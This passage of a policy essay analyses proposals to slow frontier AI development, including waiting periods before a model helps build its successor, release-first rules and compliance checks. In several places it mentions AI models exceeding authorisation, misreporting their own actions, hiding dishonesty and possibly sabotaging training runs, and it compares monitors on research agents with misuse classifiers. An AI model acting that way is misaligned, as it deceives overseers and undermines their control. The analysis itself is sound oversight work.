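The law would need a clear event to start the 14 days. Kwon and Casper describe two approaches. The first depends on how the company uses the model, for instance whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the danger directly, but officials would have to trust the company's description. The second depends on something measurable, such as the total computing power staff have used to run the model. This is easier to verify and would let a small group test a model for a day without triggering the rule. But it is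 a poor measure of risk, since a few agents with access to the training code could do more harm than thousands fixing spreadsheets. A law could use both, with the measurable limit as a backstop.

Documents also can't replace access, because under a disclosure rule outside researchers would learn that a better model exists but couldn't study it. The essay *Model access for third parties* ranks the ways these researchers could lose access to the best models. Models that companies never release rank first, ahead of delays before release and safeguards that block outsiders' work. The essay sees some value in giving governments access to internal models, but expresses a little concern about governments having much better access than the public.

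Other dangerous industries already have rules of this kind. In the United States, a laboratory needs a federal registration to possess the Ebola virus for any purpose, and a company needs a permit to test a new pesticide before selling it. Nuclear inspectors work on site. These examples show that regulators can see a product before it reaches the market and still protect trade secrets. A drawback is that each regime needs specialists, whom AI companies are hiring too.

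### Amodei's proposed speed limit

Disclosure tells people about a fast-moving company but doesn't directly slow it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements of the law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little human involvement.

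Under the proposal, a company that has trained a new model would have to wait before using it to help develop a more capable one. According to Patel, the wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Anthropic has adopted its own shorter wait, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes as an experimental 14-day period for research that expands AI capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this period could grow over time.

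The table shows how far the frontier moves during each wait if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The last column gives the horizon of the company's newest model on the day the wait ends, assuming a 27-hour horizon at the start.

| Wait | Growth in time horizon | Newest model when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 30 hours |
| 60 days | 46% | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | 48 hours |

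These figures overstate how much a wait would slow a company down today. Staff can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Suppose AI has raised a company's pace to 1.9 times its old level, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, and that the rise was even over a year. Using models that are 90 days older would lower the pace to about 1.7 times the old level, a loss of roughly 12%. A 14-day wait would lower the pace by less than 2%.

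The wait matters much more if AI becomes able to build its successor quickly. Each generation then takes at least the wait plus the building time. The next table gives the maximum number of generations in a year.

| Time to build the successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
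| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows at most about four turns a year, however fast the AI works. That makes it a sensible kind of limit for this danger, because it restricts development little when progress is slow and a great deal when progress is explosive. But it does not cap how much a model improves in one turn, so a company could still make a jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview, or larger.

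A wait also gives people time to test. Fourteen days is enough for one of METR's time-horizon measurements but leaves little time to act on the result. It is still much longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review. Ninety days allows several rounds of tests but not a six-month laboratory trial. But a wait alone doesn't require anyone to act on the results. A model that fails a test on day 20 could still start research on day 91 unless another rule prevents it. This is one reason for Amodei to propose audits and risk assessments in the same law.

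Anthropic announced other measures along with the 14 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work and that Amodei called the model's six-week delay "very substantial". At the recent pace, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks.

News reports differ on what Anthropic is delaying. Radar Digital says the company has delayed pretraining its next model until January 2027. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Delaying pretraining would hold back the model for everyone, including Anthropic's researchers, while pausing only releases would extend the time that staff have more advanced models than the public.

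Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The company races to build the strongest models so that its safety practices will lead other companies to improve theirs. Mowshowitz considers even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

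Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, and would let a federal law override state laws on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas that it already covers. He adds that lawsuits alone aren't enough, because companies' incentives don't line up with the risk. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weaker federal law, California and New York could lose even the confidential summaries that their laws now provide for.

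### Proposals to release a model first

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that time. His amendment would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for internal research and development. It has no waiting period after release, and Brinton concedes that it would not slow progress enough on its own.

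The next table applies each rule to Mythos-class models, counting from the day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the first public model of that class, came out on 9 June.

| Rule | First day of use for AI research |
|---|---|
| None | 24 February |
| 14-day wait | 10 March |
| 60-day wait | 25 April |
| 90-day wait | 25 May |
| Public release first (Brinton) | 9 June |
| 90 days of public use first (Patel) | 7 September |

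If the 19 days when the public could not use Fable 5 didn't count, Patel's date would move to 26 September. The last two dates are probably later than they would have been under a real rule, because a company that could not use its best model for research until the public had it would have a strong reason to finish the safeguards sooner.

That incentive is the main attraction of a release-first rule. Work on a release now competes with research for staff and computing power. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites an estimate from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. A rule that blocked research use before release would therefore affect a large and growing part of what the company does with its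 models.

Patel also expects that people and governments would see how capable AI had become, that developers could use lessons from real use to improve alignment, and that a company would find it harder to gather power in secret. He does not ask companies to release every model, or to release one before its safeguards are ready. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the 90 days.

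The same incentive could also lead a company to release a model too early. Today, a company that isn't sure about its classifiers can delay the launch and keep using the model internally. Under Patel's amendment, each week of delay would hold up the research that depends on the model. Managers might then accept weaker safeguards or urge a regulator to approve the launch quickly. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, so the testing and audits in Amodei's proposal would still be needed.

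### Whether a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for AI research

Patel mainly argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build the next generation of AI. He compares a company that does so to an owner who decides a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before releasing a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

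Patel's argument that a finding that stops a model's release should also stop the research is right for only some of the reasons a company might hold a model back. It is right for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported its own actions. An agent like that is more dangerous working on a company's training code than on a customer's spreadsheet, and it may put faults into its successor that nobody notices.

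Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because outsiders could have used its hacking skills for attacks. The danger came from the user, and a company knows its employees and can monitor them. A perfectly obedient model could be too dangerous to sell to the public and still be reasonably safe for a few hundred vetted researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both rely on this difference when they require fewer protections against misuse by their own staff.

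Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon can't be good enough to catch a rogue group of agents in a data centre. This is less convincing than the pit bull argument, because the two jobs need different tools. A classifier that screens biology questions has to withstand thousands of strangers trying new tricks every day, without blocking students and doctors. A monitor on research agents looks at code and commands, can read far more of the model's reasoning, and can interrupt legitimate work without losing a customer. A company could be bad at the first job and adequate at the second, though a failure at the first would be a reason to check the second.

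The objection assumes that the weights stay inside the company, but a thief would get the model without any of the company's checks on its staff. It also doesn't address a worry that Patel and Brinton share with many others, that a company with an obedient model could secretly pull far ahead. That worry can justify a release-first rule even if the pit bull argument fails for misuse.

Public use would also provide evidence that a company can't easily produce alone. Testers would need about 1.5 million responses to have a good chance of catching the rare dishonesty that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. A product that gives ten million responses a day produces that many in less than four hours, although someone still has to recognise the dishonest response.

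AdamYedidia found the essay largely persuasive but was less convinced that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. This doubt is reasonable. Customers don't give a model access to the company's training runs, so a model that would sabotage those runs given the chance could behave well in public for far longer than 90 days. The public version would also carry safeguards that the research version may lack. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been out for 90 days, but the public would have tested Fable, not Mythos. AdamYedidia would prefer to stop frontier progress altogether, but still regards Patel's amendment as a big improvement on Amodei's plan.

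So an early release can expose a model that misbehaves carelessly, but is much less likely to reveal one that hides its misbehavior. A company would still need to test the model with realistic access to the company's own systems, perhaps during the same 90 days.

### Deciding what is new, and checking that companies wait

Any rule that imposes a waiting period must define what counts as a new model. If each checkpoint starts a new 90-day wait, staff can never use a recent one, and even safety fixes are delayed by three months. If only a new name or a new pretraining run starts the wait, a company can keep training a cleared model to improve it and never wait again.

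A limit on capability gains works better, but only if each update is compared with the last model that completed its wait. Suppose a rule exempts updates that gain no more than two points on an index such as the AECI, and a company makes a half-point update every week. If each update is compared with the previous week's model, every update is exempt, even though the model gains eight points in 16 weeks, as much as the jump to Mythos Preview. The fifth update would exceed the limit if it were compared with the last model that completed its wait. Measurement error remains a problem, since a two-point difference could easily be noise, so a regulator might add simpler triggers, such as a large amount of further training compute.

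"Helping to build a successor" is just as hard to define. Writing training code clearly counts, while testing the new model doesn't, because otherwise nobody could learn anything about it during the wait. But a company might use the model to generate training data and store it until day 91, or ask it to solve a mathematical problem that happens to improve a training method. It could also train a smaller model on the new one's answers and use the smaller model immediately. Anthropic's 14 days apply to research that expands capabilities, so safety research is exempt. That exemption is reasonable, but better monitoring tools can also make it easier to run more agents on capability work.

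Outsiders can easily check half of a release-first rule, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. But a company could offer a model at a price nobody would pay, or to only a handful of customers, and call it public. To check the other half, outsiders would need to know whether staff are using a better model in the meantime, which they can't see under this rule or Amodei's plan.

To check whether a company follows a rule on internal use, someone has to see which models ran on which projects. Companies can record this automatically, as Anthropic intends to do for its critical AI development work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare a sample of the logs with what researchers say they did. A company determined to cheat could keep some work out of the logs, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential. They also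 suggest that a regulator could restrict a company's public products until it follows the rules on internal use. This restriction would hurt the company far more than a $1 million fine, but under a release-first rule it would also stop the clock on the company's next model.

Anthropic could make its 14-day wait more binding without a new law. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If the framework included the wait, skipping it would break California law as well as a promise. Anthropic could still remove the wait, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.
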